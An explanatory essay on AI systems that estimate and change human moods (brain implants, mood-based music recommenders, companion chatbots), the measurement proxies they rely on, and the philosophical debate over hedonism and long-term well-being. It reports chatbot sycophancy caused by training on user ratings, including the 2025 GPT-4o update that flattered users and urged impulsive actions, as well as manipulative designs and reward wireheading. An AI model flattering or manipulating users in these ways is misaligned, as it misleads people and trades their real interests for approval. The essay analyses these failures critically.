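# AI Systems That Optimize Human Emotional and Experiential States

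## How a machine can sense and change what a person feels

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems estimate how a person feels and then act to change it. Surgeons have implanted stimulators that send current into a patient's brain when they detect a signal of low mood. Music services pick songs to calm or energize a listener. Companion chatbots, which people use as a friend, partner or confidant, comfort their users and sometimes flatter them. These systems have little engineering in common, but all of them act on a person's *felt state*, which is what the person is experiencing at a given time, such as mood, pleasure, calm or distress.

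A felt state differs from *well-being*, which is how well a person's life is going for that person. Someone can be anxious for a month, for example, while their life is going well. Philosophers disagree about whether well-being consists only of felt states, which is partly why people disagree about what these machines should do.

### The loop

A *closed-loop* system measures a state, acts on it, measures again and adjusts. Each cycle has six steps. A sensor picks up a signal from the person, and software uses the signal to estimate what the person feels. The system evaluates this estimate against its *objective*, the quantity that designers built or trained it to increase. It then selects an action, the action affects the person (or fails to), and the sensor takes a new reading. An open-loop system doesn't use measurements to adjust its actions. For example, an open-loop brain stimulator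 delivers current at preset intervals regardless of what the brain is doing (Langbein, Boddeti and colleagues, 2025, *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*).

In the depression implant that Langbein and colleagues review, electrodes in the amygdala, a deep brain region involved in emotion, detect fast electrical activity that rises when the patient's symptoms are bad. A measurable sign of a condition, like this activity, is called a *biomarker*. When the device detects it, it sends a brief, weak current to another site to try to relieve the symptoms, and the electrodes keep recording.

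A music recommender adjusts to its listener more slowly. *Affective Music Recommendation* (Chan, Bannister and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs on the platforms of LUCID, a Toronto company whose users include older adults with dementia and ordinary customers who want to focus, wake up, calm down or sleep. Listeners rate their mood before and after a session, and the platform logs how much of each song they play and whether they like it. A model trained on these logs predicts how a listener would respond to each possible next song. A formula combines the predictions into a single score, and the researchers train the recommender to favor songs that score well. It chooses each song based on the listener's history, which includes their responses to earlier songs. The researchers did all of the training offline, on predicted responses, because they thought it wrong to try out untested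 mood changes on people who may be unable to skip a song or say that they are distressed.

A companion chatbot uses the user's words as its sensor reading. Its language model forms some estimate of mood from them, often without producing a number, and the reply is the action. The user's next message is the new measurement. The model's objective comes from its earlier training, usually through *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and repeats those that earn a higher score, called the reward.

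### Rules, side effects and mood scores

Three designs fit the description so far, and they carry different risks.

The simplest kind of device follows a fixed rule. In what Langbein and colleagues call responsive stimulation, a triggering event in the brain signal turns on a current for a fixed time. Adaptive stimulation is a little more flexible, since the device changes its settings as the signal changes. Neither needs to learn what pleases the patient. Only the clinicians who chose the threshold have an objective in mind, and a device that just follows their rule cannot find a new, unwelcome way to make the signal go away.

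Other systems learn to maximize a score that depends partly on the user's mood. A recommender may learn from plays, skips and viewing time, and a chatbot from users' ratings of its replies. People in some moods keep listening, and people who have just been complimented tend to give good ratings, so training can reward a system for affecting users' feelings, though no designer chose that effect. One likely result is *sycophancy*, agreement or praise that the facts do not warrant, given because it pleases the user.

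In the remaining design, mood or well-being is itself the score. The LUCID recommender shows how short the step is. Its score for each song is

$$R = \lambda_r \hat r + \lambda_e \hat e + \lambda_v \hat v + \lambda_a \hat a$$

where the four hatted terms are the predicted like or dislike, the share of the song played, the pleasantness of the listener's mood (*valence*) and how activated the listener feels (*arousal*). Each λ is a weight between −1 and 1. A negative weight on arousal would suit a sleep playlist. Chan and colleagues put all the weight on the two mood terms. Had they put it on the other two, the same software would have been an ordinary engagement recommender, and a listener could not have told from the screen which one was running.

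Few products yet seem to use mood as the explicit score to optimize. Mood-tagged playlists are routine, according to *MeloTune* (2026), which describes a smartphone music system, but its developers knew of no deployed service that forecast a listener's mood and used the forecast to choose what played next. Research on chatbots has gone further. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model at the Chinese company Tencent on conversations with a simulated user, played by another language model with a persona, a goal and a hidden intention. The simulated user updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply, and the final score, divided by 100, was the reward. *EIBench* (2026) describes a version that also rewards each turn that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. Being less upset is a felt state, but willingness to engage is closer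 to what an ordinary engagement score measures.

Wang and colleagues' model went from 13.3 to 79.2 on a 100-point test of emotional support, close to the best commercial models of mid-2025. However, the test used the same kind of simulated user as the training did. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the test's scores track established psychological questionnaires, but the result shows only that the model learned to satisfy a language model simulating a person in distress. The LUCID result needs similar caution, since the improvement Chan and colleagues report is in *predicted* mood.

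### What can be measured, and how it goes wrong

Because no sensor can directly measure what a person feels, every system relies on a *proxy*. This is a measurable stand-in for what the system's designers care about, and each proxy fails in its own way.

The most direct way to learn what a person feels is to ask. In a momentary self-report, people usually rate their valence and arousal on a simple scale. They do not always answer, and the gaps are not random. LUCID's logs contain 8,784 ratings from before a session but only 5,319 from after one. Listeners who fall asleep to the sleep playlist give no second rating, and those who give up in irritation may not either. In a study of obsessive-compulsive disorder, Langbein and colleagues report that patients tended to log their symptoms when these were mild and to stop when they were severe. A system that learns from such answers has the least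 data on the people who are doing worst.

Social scientists like life-satisfaction questions, but people answering them judge their whole lives rather than report a feeling. Researchers at the Happier Lives Institute, a non-profit, argue that theories equating well-being with life satisfaction amount to theories about getting what one wants from life overall. If so, we can learn rather little from a satisfaction score about how someone felt on a given day, and the score will change too slowly to guide a system that acts every few minutes.

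Symptom scales add up the signs of a disorder, and researchers use similar questionnaires for loneliness or dependence. These questionnaires measure the items they list well, but they miss everything else and do not show why a score changed. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks and found slightly less loneliness at the end. They note that they had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could account for the change.

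A chatbot can estimate a person's mood from text, without a questionnaire. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, tested this on 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a site where people tag each post with their own mood. Classifiers mistook negative posts for positive ones, or the reverse, more often when the writer was a man, and language models showed the same bias. Human readers were also less accurate with men. In a smaller dataset, annotators misidentified the emotion a writer had described 27.8% of the time for men and 23.6% for women. A support service that relied on such software would be more likely to overlook distress in men than in women.

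Checking one language model against another will not expose such errors. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) found that human readers did not clearly agree on an emotion label for many lines of dialogue, yet eight language models chose the same label 59% to 69% of the time, depending on the dataset. The models interpret dialogue in similar ways, but that is no evidence that they are right about the speaker.

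Facial expressions are the best-studied sign of what a person feels, but they are an unreliable one. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) draws on a meta-analysis by Duran and Fernandez-Dols of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. People made the expected face (a scowl in anger, a smile in happiness) in only about 19% of emotional episodes, and the average correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measured emotion was 0.32. That is better than chance but much too weak to tell what a particular person feels. Among 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, eight produced the broad, eye-wrinkling smile that many people take for a sign of real joy, and all eight were interacting with somebody at the time. In a second group, 25 of 119 smiled this way. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than the winner's reported happiness did.

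Newer face-reading software still often fails to match what people say they feel. When Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, showed film clips to 148 Korean adults, the software's readings correlated with the viewers' own ratings at 0.43 for joy and 0.28 for anxiety, and not significantly for sadness. They had already excluded several people because the program registered their eyebrow shape or makeup as sadness, or their naturally large eyes as fear. In *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, the software's estimate of pleasantness correlated with self-report at 0.87 in one group of participants and 0.46 in the other. Its estimate of arousal did not track self-report in either group. Face-reading can therefore work for pleasantness under favorable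 conditions, but a phone propped on a kitchen table will often not provide them.

Reading emotion from voices has a similar problem, with a clearer cause. Developers mostly train emotion software on the judgments of outside listeners, because these are cheap to collect. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared models of this kind with speakers' own ratings, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When a voice model rated how activated people were during unscripted monologues, it agreed with outside listeners at 0.48 and with the speakers themselves at 0.03. On pleasantness, most models reached about 0.3, but a language model working from the transcript reached as high as 0.8 when the talk mattered personally to the speaker. People tell companion chatbots about things that matter to them, so a chatbot may judge whether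 a user feels good or bad more accurately than the averages suggest, though the same probably isn't true of how agitated the user is.

Neural signals do not avoid these problems, because a signal linked to one state can also appear in others. Langbein and colleagues describe two patients with binge-eating disorder in whom a slow rhythm in the nucleus accumbens, a region tied to reward, came just before an episode of uncontrolled eating. The same rhythm also appeared during sleep. Biomarkers can also differ between people and brain regions. Fast activity in the amygdala of one depressed patient went with worse symptoms, while fast activity in a different region of another patient's brain went with milder ones. Miao (2026) reviews closed-loop stimulation much more enthusiastically and includes exploratory uses in healthy people, but still lists validating biomarkers among the unsolved problems.

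Mood biomarkers also depend on self-reports. Researchers find them by recording the brain while patients report how they feel, then looking for activity that rises and falls with the reports. If the reports are biased, the biomarker will be too. Barrett and colleagues argue more generally that any measure of an emotional state depends at some point on human judgment.

### From felt states to a life going well

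Even if a system could measure feelings perfectly, whether feeling better makes a person's life better would depend on what well-being is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sets out three main theories. Hedonists think well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. Objective list theorists think things such as knowledge and friendship are good for a person, and not only because they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. A hedonist can therefore treat an accurate mood rating as a measure of well-being itself, while for the others it is at best one piece of evidence.

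A system can raise its score and still fail the person, and three more terms help describe how. *Wireheading* is raising a reward or pleasure signal directly instead of bringing about what the signal was meant to track. It can happen in the machine, as when a recommender corrupts its own log of ratings, or in the person, as when an implant makes a patient feel content though nothing in their life has improved. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, usually without the person seeing how it works. A chatbot that makes its user feel guilty for logging off is an example. *Endorsement on reflection* is a person's approval of a state or change after informed and unpressured thought about it. For example, someone can enjoy talking to a chatbot until three in the morning but, after thinking it over a week later, wish it had not kept them up.

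What an AI system ought to be made to pursue or respect is its *alignment target*, which may differ from the score that trained it. There are five main positions on whether a felt state may play that part:

- Felt experience should be the target, because pleasure and freedom from suffering are what make a life good.
- The target should be lasting well-being, which may require a system to accept a worse mood now for the sake of a better life over months or years.
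- Each person should choose which moods a system helps to bring about, and the system should serve that choice.
- A system should change how people feel only in ways that they would endorse on reflection.
- Mood should stay out of the objective altogether, so that a system may notice distress and respond to it but earns nothing for making a mood score rise.

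## The case for making felt experience the target

People who want machines to pursue good feeling for its own sake can appeal to hedonism about well-being. On this theory, pleasure is good only because it is pleasant, as the philosopher Roger Crisp puts it in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*. Hedonists needn't recommend short-sighted indulgence; by their standard, a monk might do better than a rock star. They count all pleasure, whatever its source and whenever it occurs, as Buscicchi explains in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (2021).

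Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, called pain and pleasure mankind's "two sovereign masters". He thought they determine both what people do and what people ought to do. A hedonist about value can accept the second claim without the first, which is much harder to defend.

The argument for building a machine on this basis runs roughly as follows:

1. A life can go better or worse for the person living it only through what that person experiences.
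2. An experience is good for the person to the extent that it feels good, and bad to the extent that it feels bad.
3. So friendship, knowledge and success are good for people only because of the experiences they bring.
4. Morality asks us to make lives go better.
5. So a machine that reliably improves experience, counting later effects and effects on other people, does what morality asks.

Step 1 draws on the idea that something cannot hurt you if you never notice it, even indirectly. Dan Weijers remarks in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) that people without training in philosophy confidently answer the general question of whether such things can hurt them, but often contradict themselves when asked about an insult made behind their back that never affects them.

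Step 3 allows that ordinary goods can improve a life. A hedonist can agree that a Nobel Prize improves the winner's life, but holds that it does so by making the winner happier. Step 4 comes from utilitarianism, because hedonism is a theory of what is good for a person and includes no requirement to promote that good. Bentham's version of utilitarianism counts everybody's pleasure equally, so a device that improved its owner's mood but made the people he lives with miserable could fail the test.

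### Engineering suffering away

The British philosopher David Pearce draws the most ambitious conclusion from these premises in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), where he proposes using drugs, genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He argues that evolution gave animals pain and anxiety because these helped their genes to spread, whatever the effect on the animals themselves. It also gave them a *hedonic treadmill*, a set of feedback mechanisms in the brain that pull mood back toward a personal baseline after good or bad events, so the joy of winning the lottery or getting married wears off. If Pearce is right, improving people's circumstances makes them happier only slowly and the gains tend to fade, so we should raise the baseline itself.

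Pearce's favorite early evidence is iproniazid, a drug American doctors gave to tuberculosis patients in the early 1950s. After a few weeks, many patients felt exceptionally happy, though most had not been depressed before. Pearce reports that they did not need ever larger doses to stay happy.

An obvious objection is that someone who cannot feel bad may not pull a hand from the fire or leave a cruel spouse. Pearce answers that feelings can guide behavior as long as they vary. A person whose moods ranged from good to sublime would still notice a drop and act on it, as people now act on a drop from contentment to misery. He calls this motivation by "gradients of bliss". The idea is coherent as engineering, but he offers little evidence that a human mind could work this way, and he admits that some of his neuroscience is "simplistic to the point of parody".

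Pearce also discusses laboratory rats that press a lever to send current to their brains' reward circuitry, and prefer this to food and sleep. He would allow a future human to choose something similar, but he isn't campaigning for it, because most of us are "intellectually quite snobbish" and want to be happy for good reasons. For a hedonist, though, that wish matters only so far as satisfying it feels good. Pearce must either show that his richer paradise is more pleasant than the rats' stimulation or accept that something besides pleasure has value. Bill Hibbard's proposal to train machines on human happiness has the same problem.

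### The appeal to severe depression

The hedonist case is most persuasive when applied to people who feel worst. In Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, Pearce discusses John Stuart Mill, Bentham's most famous follower, who was depressed in his early twenties. Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he worked for came about, and realized that he would not. Telling a person in this condition that a good life needs knowledge and achievement as well as pleasure seems beside the point, since they may have plenty of both.

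HedWeb's *The Hedonistic Imperative (2026)*, an unsigned successor to Pearce's manifesto on the same website, adds that severe suffering undermines a person's capacity to choose, so relieving it gives them more autonomy. It also admits that severely depressed people cannot easily judge what they would want once the depression lifted, which supports the case against making felt experience the target. It proposes seeking consent during better periods and using advance directives, in which people record their wishes ahead of time.

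None of this requires hedonism. People who think friendship and knowledge are good in themselves also think misery is bad, and depression damages friendships and makes it hard to learn. An implant that relieves a patient's despair is therefore easy to defend on nearly any theory of well-being. Hedonists disagree with others about whether a machine should make people who are already doing reasonably well feel even better if they would lose some of their other goods, such as friendship or knowledge.

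### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, devised a thought experiment to isolate that disagreement. Neuropsychologists offer to stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose the experiences in advance, two years' worth at a time, and in the tank you believe they are real. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you outside. Nozick expected readers to refuse. He suggested that they want to do things as well as experience doing them, and that they want to be a certain kind of person, whereas somebody who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or anything else. He thought they also want contact with a reality that people did not make.

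Philosophers long treated this as a knock-down refutation of hedonism. Set out as an argument, with help from the reconstruction by Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, it goes like this:

1. If hedonism is true, a very pleasant life in the machine is better for a person than a less pleasant life in reality.
2. Even when they set aside their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality.
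3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake, and not for the pleasure it brings.
4. The best explanation of *that* is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
5. So a less pleasant real life can be better for a person than a life in the machine, and hedonism is false.

The argument depends mainly on the words "best explanation." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that we cannot simply deduce what is valuable from what most people value. Most people value wealth, but it does not follow that those who don't are mistaken. A critic can therefore attack the argument by finding a better explanation for the refusals.

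In 1989 Nozick added a case that involves no machine. A man takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children, but critics only pretend to admire his work, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. He never finds out, so his life feels wonderful to him, but few of us would want such a life for our own children.

### What people choose when the question changes

Since the argument starts from what people prefer, researchers have tested it by asking them. Weijers gave Nozick's original wording to first-year students of marketing and philosophy. Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, reversed the question. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he had undergraduates imagine learning that their life so far had been a simulation and that they could now unplug. Some were told nothing about their real life, others that they were prisoners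 in a maximum-security jail, and others that they were millionaire artists in Monaco.

Weijers then wrote a version meant to remove as much bias as possible. In it, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Participants say which life would be best for Boris from now on. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but made the two lives equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, offered American online workers a place in a machine of their own, with or without being told that all their family and friends had already entered separate ones.

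| The choice | Tested by | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave your real life (Nozick's wording) | Weijers | 79 | 16% |
| Stay in the machine; real life not described | De Brigard | 24 | 46% |
| Stay in the machine; real life is prison | De Brigard | 24 | 87% |
| Stay in the machine; real life is Monaco | De Brigard | 24 | 50% |
| Advise Boris; machine far more enjoyable | Weijers | about 80 | 55% |
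| Advise Boris; both lives equally happy | Rowland | 81 | 10% |
| Enter a machine yourself; family stays out | Weijers | 140 | 42% |
| Enter a machine yourself; family already in others | Weijers | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard's explanation is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, collects evidence for it from ordinary life. In one experiment, students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap at no cost, but only about 10% did. Entering the experience machine would mean swapping everything one has. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still defends this explanation and adds aversion to risk.

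In the Monaco version, people who cared most about reality should have unplugged, and so should people who cared most about pleasure, assuming that a millionaire artist enjoys life more than an undergraduate. Half stayed, which suggests that many people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. The groups were tiny, however, and the results for the Monaco version and the version with no description differed by only one student.

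This attachment is also probably not all *bias*. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that a person who unplugs loses everyone they have ever loved. In Weijers's 2018 surveys, acceptance rose by 26 percentage points when the scenario put participants' families and friends in machines of their own. Wanting to stay with particular people is very different from being reluctant to give up a mug. Kawall, in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-being*, notes that most of us would also refuse a happier and more productive *real* life if it meant never seeing our families again. So people can refuse to plug in for reasons other than a preference for reality. This doesn't obviously help the hedonist, who has to explain why people would give up so much happiness for their families.

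Preference for the status quo seems to explain only part of the shift in Weijers's results. Acceptance rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's wording and the Boris case. Removing distractions from the scenario added 16 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality added another 12. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken the preference for the status quo, so that preference could account for more than the last 12 points. Even with all three changes, almost half of the participants chose reality for Boris. Weijers concluded that the revised scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

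In Weijers's test, about a third of those who turned down Nozick's machine did so because they doubted it would work as described or otherwise ignored what the scenario told them. Professional philosophers did no better in Löhr's study, *The experience machine and the expertise defense*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the case in some way, compared with 39% of laypeople.

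Rowland's result seems to count heavily against hedonism, since a hedonist should be indifferent between two equally happy lives. The survey had no option for "it makes no difference", a flaw that is described as severe in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rowland has a decent answer, because participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 who picked reality said that it made no difference. The *freebie problem* is more serious. Even if you are 99% sure that only pleasure matters, you should pick reality when you lose no pleasure by doing so, in case reality matters too. The 90% who picked reality gave it some weight, but the survey doesn't measure how much.

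Rowland thinks many people believe that reality is good for us in itself but that a large enough difference in pleasure outweighs it. This mixed view fits the table better than hedonism or Nozick's position does. Few choose the machine when the pleasure is equal, about half do when it is much greater, and nearly everyone does when the alternative is prison. The view also fits an exploratory finding from Weijers's 2018 survey of 140 people, in which those who had felt more depressed during the past week were more likely to accept the machine. This is weak evidence at best, because Weijers tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, and depression was not a predictor in the companion survey.

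Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. Pills are familiar, which may explain some of the rise. But people also give up less with the pill. They still see the real world and deal with real people, as they would on a stimulant such as amphetamine, but feel better than the situation warrants. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much people value reality. The pill is the more useful case here, though only about half of the participants wanted even that, because a mood implant or a calming playlist is much more like the pill than the machine.

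### Explaining the intuition away

These experiments support the hedonist's complaint that reactions to the machine are unreliable. This weakens an argument against hedonism but isn't evidence for it. The experiments also don't answer the case of the deceived husband and father, which involves no unfamiliar technology and no change to the reader's own life. A hedonist may suspect that our disapproval of the man's family affects our judgment of how his life is going for *him*. That is possible, but most people who imagine being in his place feel sorry for themselves as well as angry at the family.

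Other hedonists accept that people value reality and try to explain why. Silverstein, in *In Defense of Happiness*, argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with the world. On this account, we learned to care about the truth because people who care about it usually end up happier. The strong form of the argument depends on the claim that only pleasure ever motivates anyone. People who refuse the experience machine seem to be counterexamples, unless they unconsciously want pleasure. A weaker form is easier to believe. Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, observes that we don't stop responding intuitively to something just because a philosopher tells us to ignore it. In real life, people who live on illusions tend to get hurt, and our dislike of the machine may still be a response to that danger.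 Rawlette suggests that we may mind the machine less if we fill in the details that would make the danger irrelevant.

This may well be how we came to value reality, but the origin of a concern does not show that it is mistaken. Pearce says that pleasure too evolved in the service of our genes, and he doesn't conclude that pleasure is worthless. The hedonist can reply that we know pleasure is good just by feeling it, whatever its origins, and that nothing similar is true of contact with reality. I think this is the hedonist's best reply, but while it gives us a reason to be confident that pleasure is good, it gives us no reason to think that nothing else is.

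Crisp would rather set aside the experience machine and ask whether anything besides pleasure is good for us. If many people shared a virtual world where climbing Kilimanjaro took as much planning, skill and nerve as it does in Tanzania, it is not obvious that the climbers would miss anything important. Crisp's question can be asked by comparing two people with equal pleasure, only one of whom has a great deal of knowledge. A reader of Crisp's post raised a practical point in the hedonist's defense by asking what piece of knowledge would be worth a severe migraine. If avoiding pain nearly always matters more than gaining other goods, those goods will seldom change what we ought to do.

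Nozick argues that a man deceived about his children's love takes pleasure in it because he believes they love him, and that he wants this to be true. Suppose a chatbot tells a novelist that her dull manuscript is brilliant, and she feels as good as she would if a good critic had honestly praised it. A hedonist can object to the likely consequences, such as rejection letters, but there may be none if she never submits the book. Many people would still say that she lacks something she cares about, and it is hard to find the error in their reasoning. Wanting readers to like your book is different from wanting to feel that they do, and a person can reasonably want both. Nozick's argument therefore doesn't defeat the case for giving felt experience a lot of weight, but it remains unproven that nothing else should count.

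### What a hedonist must still concede

Even a convinced hedonist has reasons to distrust a machine that maximizes a mood score, because the hedonist values the feeling and the score is only a measurement of it. When a voice model's ratings barely agree with the speakers' own, a system that raises those ratings may do nothing a hedonist cares about. Intervening directly in the brain does not remove the problem. As HedWeb's manifesto concedes, we might change the neural activity that accompanies a bad feeling without changing the feeling.

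Hedonists also disagree about what the sensor should measure. Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, distinguishes theories on which enjoyment has a special feeling tone from theories on which any experience counts as enjoyment if we take a certain attitude toward it, such as wanting it. A rating of how pleasant someone feels suits the feeling-tone theory. On the other theory, listening to a sad song might count as enjoyment if the listener badly wants to hear it, even if they give a low rating for pleasantness.

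Hedonists also have their own reason to prefer objectives with a long horizon. They count pleasure over a whole life, so a pleasant evening that leads to a wretched year is a loss. Pearce stresses timing. He attributes nicotine's addictiveness to its speed, about seven seconds from inhalation to reward, and guesses that crack cocaine would do far less damage if the rush came ten days late. A system that checks a person's mood every few minutes and repeats whatever raised it likewise favors quick rewards.

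Adding up the moments correctly may not be enough either. Nozick asks us to imagine two lives with the same total happiness, one in which happiness rises over time and one in which it falls. Most people prefer the rising one, and would give up some total happiness to have it. A strict hedonist has to call this preference a mistake, even when parents have it for their children.

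## The case for aiming at lasting well-being

Some people think a machine may aim at a person's good as long as its designers judge it by how the person's life goes over months or years, even if some evenings are less pleasant. Hedonists have a reason to prefer this longer view. People who think friendship and knowledge are good in themselves can accept it too, though they will want the designers to measure more than mood.

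Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend this view for chatbots. They ask large language model providers to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Ordinary training would stay in place for coding, summarizing and similar work. By well-being they mean roughly how far a conversation supports a person's later functioning and life outcomes, such as less regret, progress toward goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. They do not commit to a philosophical theory of well-being.

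### Training on the next turn

Companies typically finish training a chatbot by showing raters two candidate replies, asking which is better, and training the model to make replies like the preferred one more likely. This works well for code when a rater can see at once whether it runs, but badly for advice about a marriage, because the rater sees only how the advice reads, and advice that agrees with the person asking reads well. According to Anderson and colleagues, a model trained this way learns to confuse sympathy for a person with agreement about what happened to them.

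Commercial incentives push in the same direction, since a company benefits when people keep talking if it charges by usage or tracks retention. Standard tests rarely catch the problem because they also grade one reply or one session at a time, while the harm may build up over weeks.

Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. A reply like "they're probably just busy" is kind and may well be true. But hearing it every few days for two months can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation, and a rater judging each reply on its own would never penalize that pattern.

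### How the discount changes the verdict

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define the benefit a user gets from a system's advice as a discounted sum. In simplified form it is

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{N} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is how well things go for the user in period $t$, $N$ is how far ahead we look, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. If the periods are weeks and $\gamma$ is 0.9, each week counts 90% as much as the one before.

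Suppose the user with the romantic puzzle could get either of two replies. We score each week, using invented numbers, by how much better or worse it goes than if she had never asked. The soothing reply scores +4 when she reads it, 0 for the next three weeks, and −1 in each of weeks four to eight, as she waits for someone who isn't interested. The challenging reply, which suggests that she ask him directly, scores −2 at first, 0 for the next three weeks, and +1 in each of weeks four to eight, because she has moved on.

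| Discount factor per week | Soothing reply | Challenging reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | −1 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 2.62 | −0.62 |
| 0 (only the day counts) | 4 | −2 |

The ranking of the two replies reverses at a weekly discount factor of about 0.917, which takes roughly 8% off for each week of delay. At this rate, a week one year from now counts for about 1% as much as the present week, and few people would plan their lives that way. Some discount is reasonable because later benefits are less certain, but rating a reply on the spot amounts to setting the factor at zero. The cutoff also matters, because even with no discount, the two replies would score equally in a study that stopped after week six.

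### Why the later score is hard to train on

A company that wanted to train on the eight-week result would face what reinforcement learning calls the *credit-assignment problem*, the difficulty of working out which actions contributed to a delayed result. Suppose a user has a conversation of forty replies with the chatbot on a Monday. Over the next eight weeks she has thirty more conversations of the same length, talks to friends, sleeps badly and gets a pay rise. She may then ignore the questionnaire. If she answers it, the company has a single score from which to judge more than a thousand replies, and much of that score may reflect the pay rise.

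Averaging over users helps, but it takes a great many of them. If one style of reply raises the eight-week score by a twentieth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's scores vary), a conventional experiment needs answers from about 6,300 people per style to have a good chance of detecting it. A style that raises on-the-spot ratings by half a standard deviation needs only about 63 per style. When a company trains on both signals, the quick ratings mostly determine what the chatbot learns, because they are far more plentiful and consistent than the eight-week scores. Anderson and colleagues describe training as gravitating toward whatever signal is dense and available. A company that sincerely wants to improve people's lives can therefore end up with a chatbot that is mainly good at pleasing them.

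They suggest three kinds of replacement signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is a grade for each reply based on features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate ambiguity, inviting her to consider the other person's perspective, and comforting her without endorsing her account. Someone would still have to check whether these features lead to better lives.

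A more expensive option is to train a second model to predict, from part of a conversation, how things will eventually turn out. Write $\Phi(s)$ for its prediction at point $s$. If a reply moves the conversation from $s$ to $s'$, the chatbot earns a bonus of

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

which is positive when the outlook has improved enough to outweigh the discount. Over a whole conversation the intermediate predictions cancel out. Only the opening prediction remains (by convention the final one is zero), and no reply can change that. The bonuses therefore supply feedback sooner without altering which behavior scores best overall. As Anderson and colleagues note, this helps with assigning credit but does not specify the goal, which people still have to choose.

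The most expensive signal comes from comparing whole conversations and favoring those that ended in less regret or greater clarity. The company doesn't have to judge each reply, but it must wait for the outcomes.

Liang and colleagues avoided waiting for real outcomes by having a language model simulate what would happen after a user acted on a chatbot's advice. They showed that outcome to the evaluator before asking for a rating. In a test with 200 people, they then compared two shopping assistants, one trained on immediate ratings and the other with this simulated hindsight. People at first rated them almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether their purchase met their requirements, the first assistant's average rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return their purchase, was 64% for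 the first and 23% for the second.

This is good evidence that later feedback can produce better advice, and the honest assistant scored almost as well on immediate satisfaction. But whether a television has 8K resolution is a fact that a participant could learn within the session. Nobody can simulate with much confidence how a romance will turn out, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer situations with many stages will need more elaborate methods.

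### What developers say they aim for

A 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, shows the risk of training on short-term feedback. OpenAI released the update in April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said that adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened its main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

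According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign of usefulness. This evidence is ambiguous, since people may return because the last answer helped or because they have come to depend on reassurance. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Anderson and colleagues think such features are useful but fragile, because they work against a model whose training still rewards approval.

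OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public rules for its models, which include a commitment to optimize replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI presents the rules as a target and does not include the exact training recipe, so outsiders cannot tell from them how much weight a user's long-term benefit gets relative to a thumbs-up. The company also wants its models to follow instructions within set limits, not to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative.

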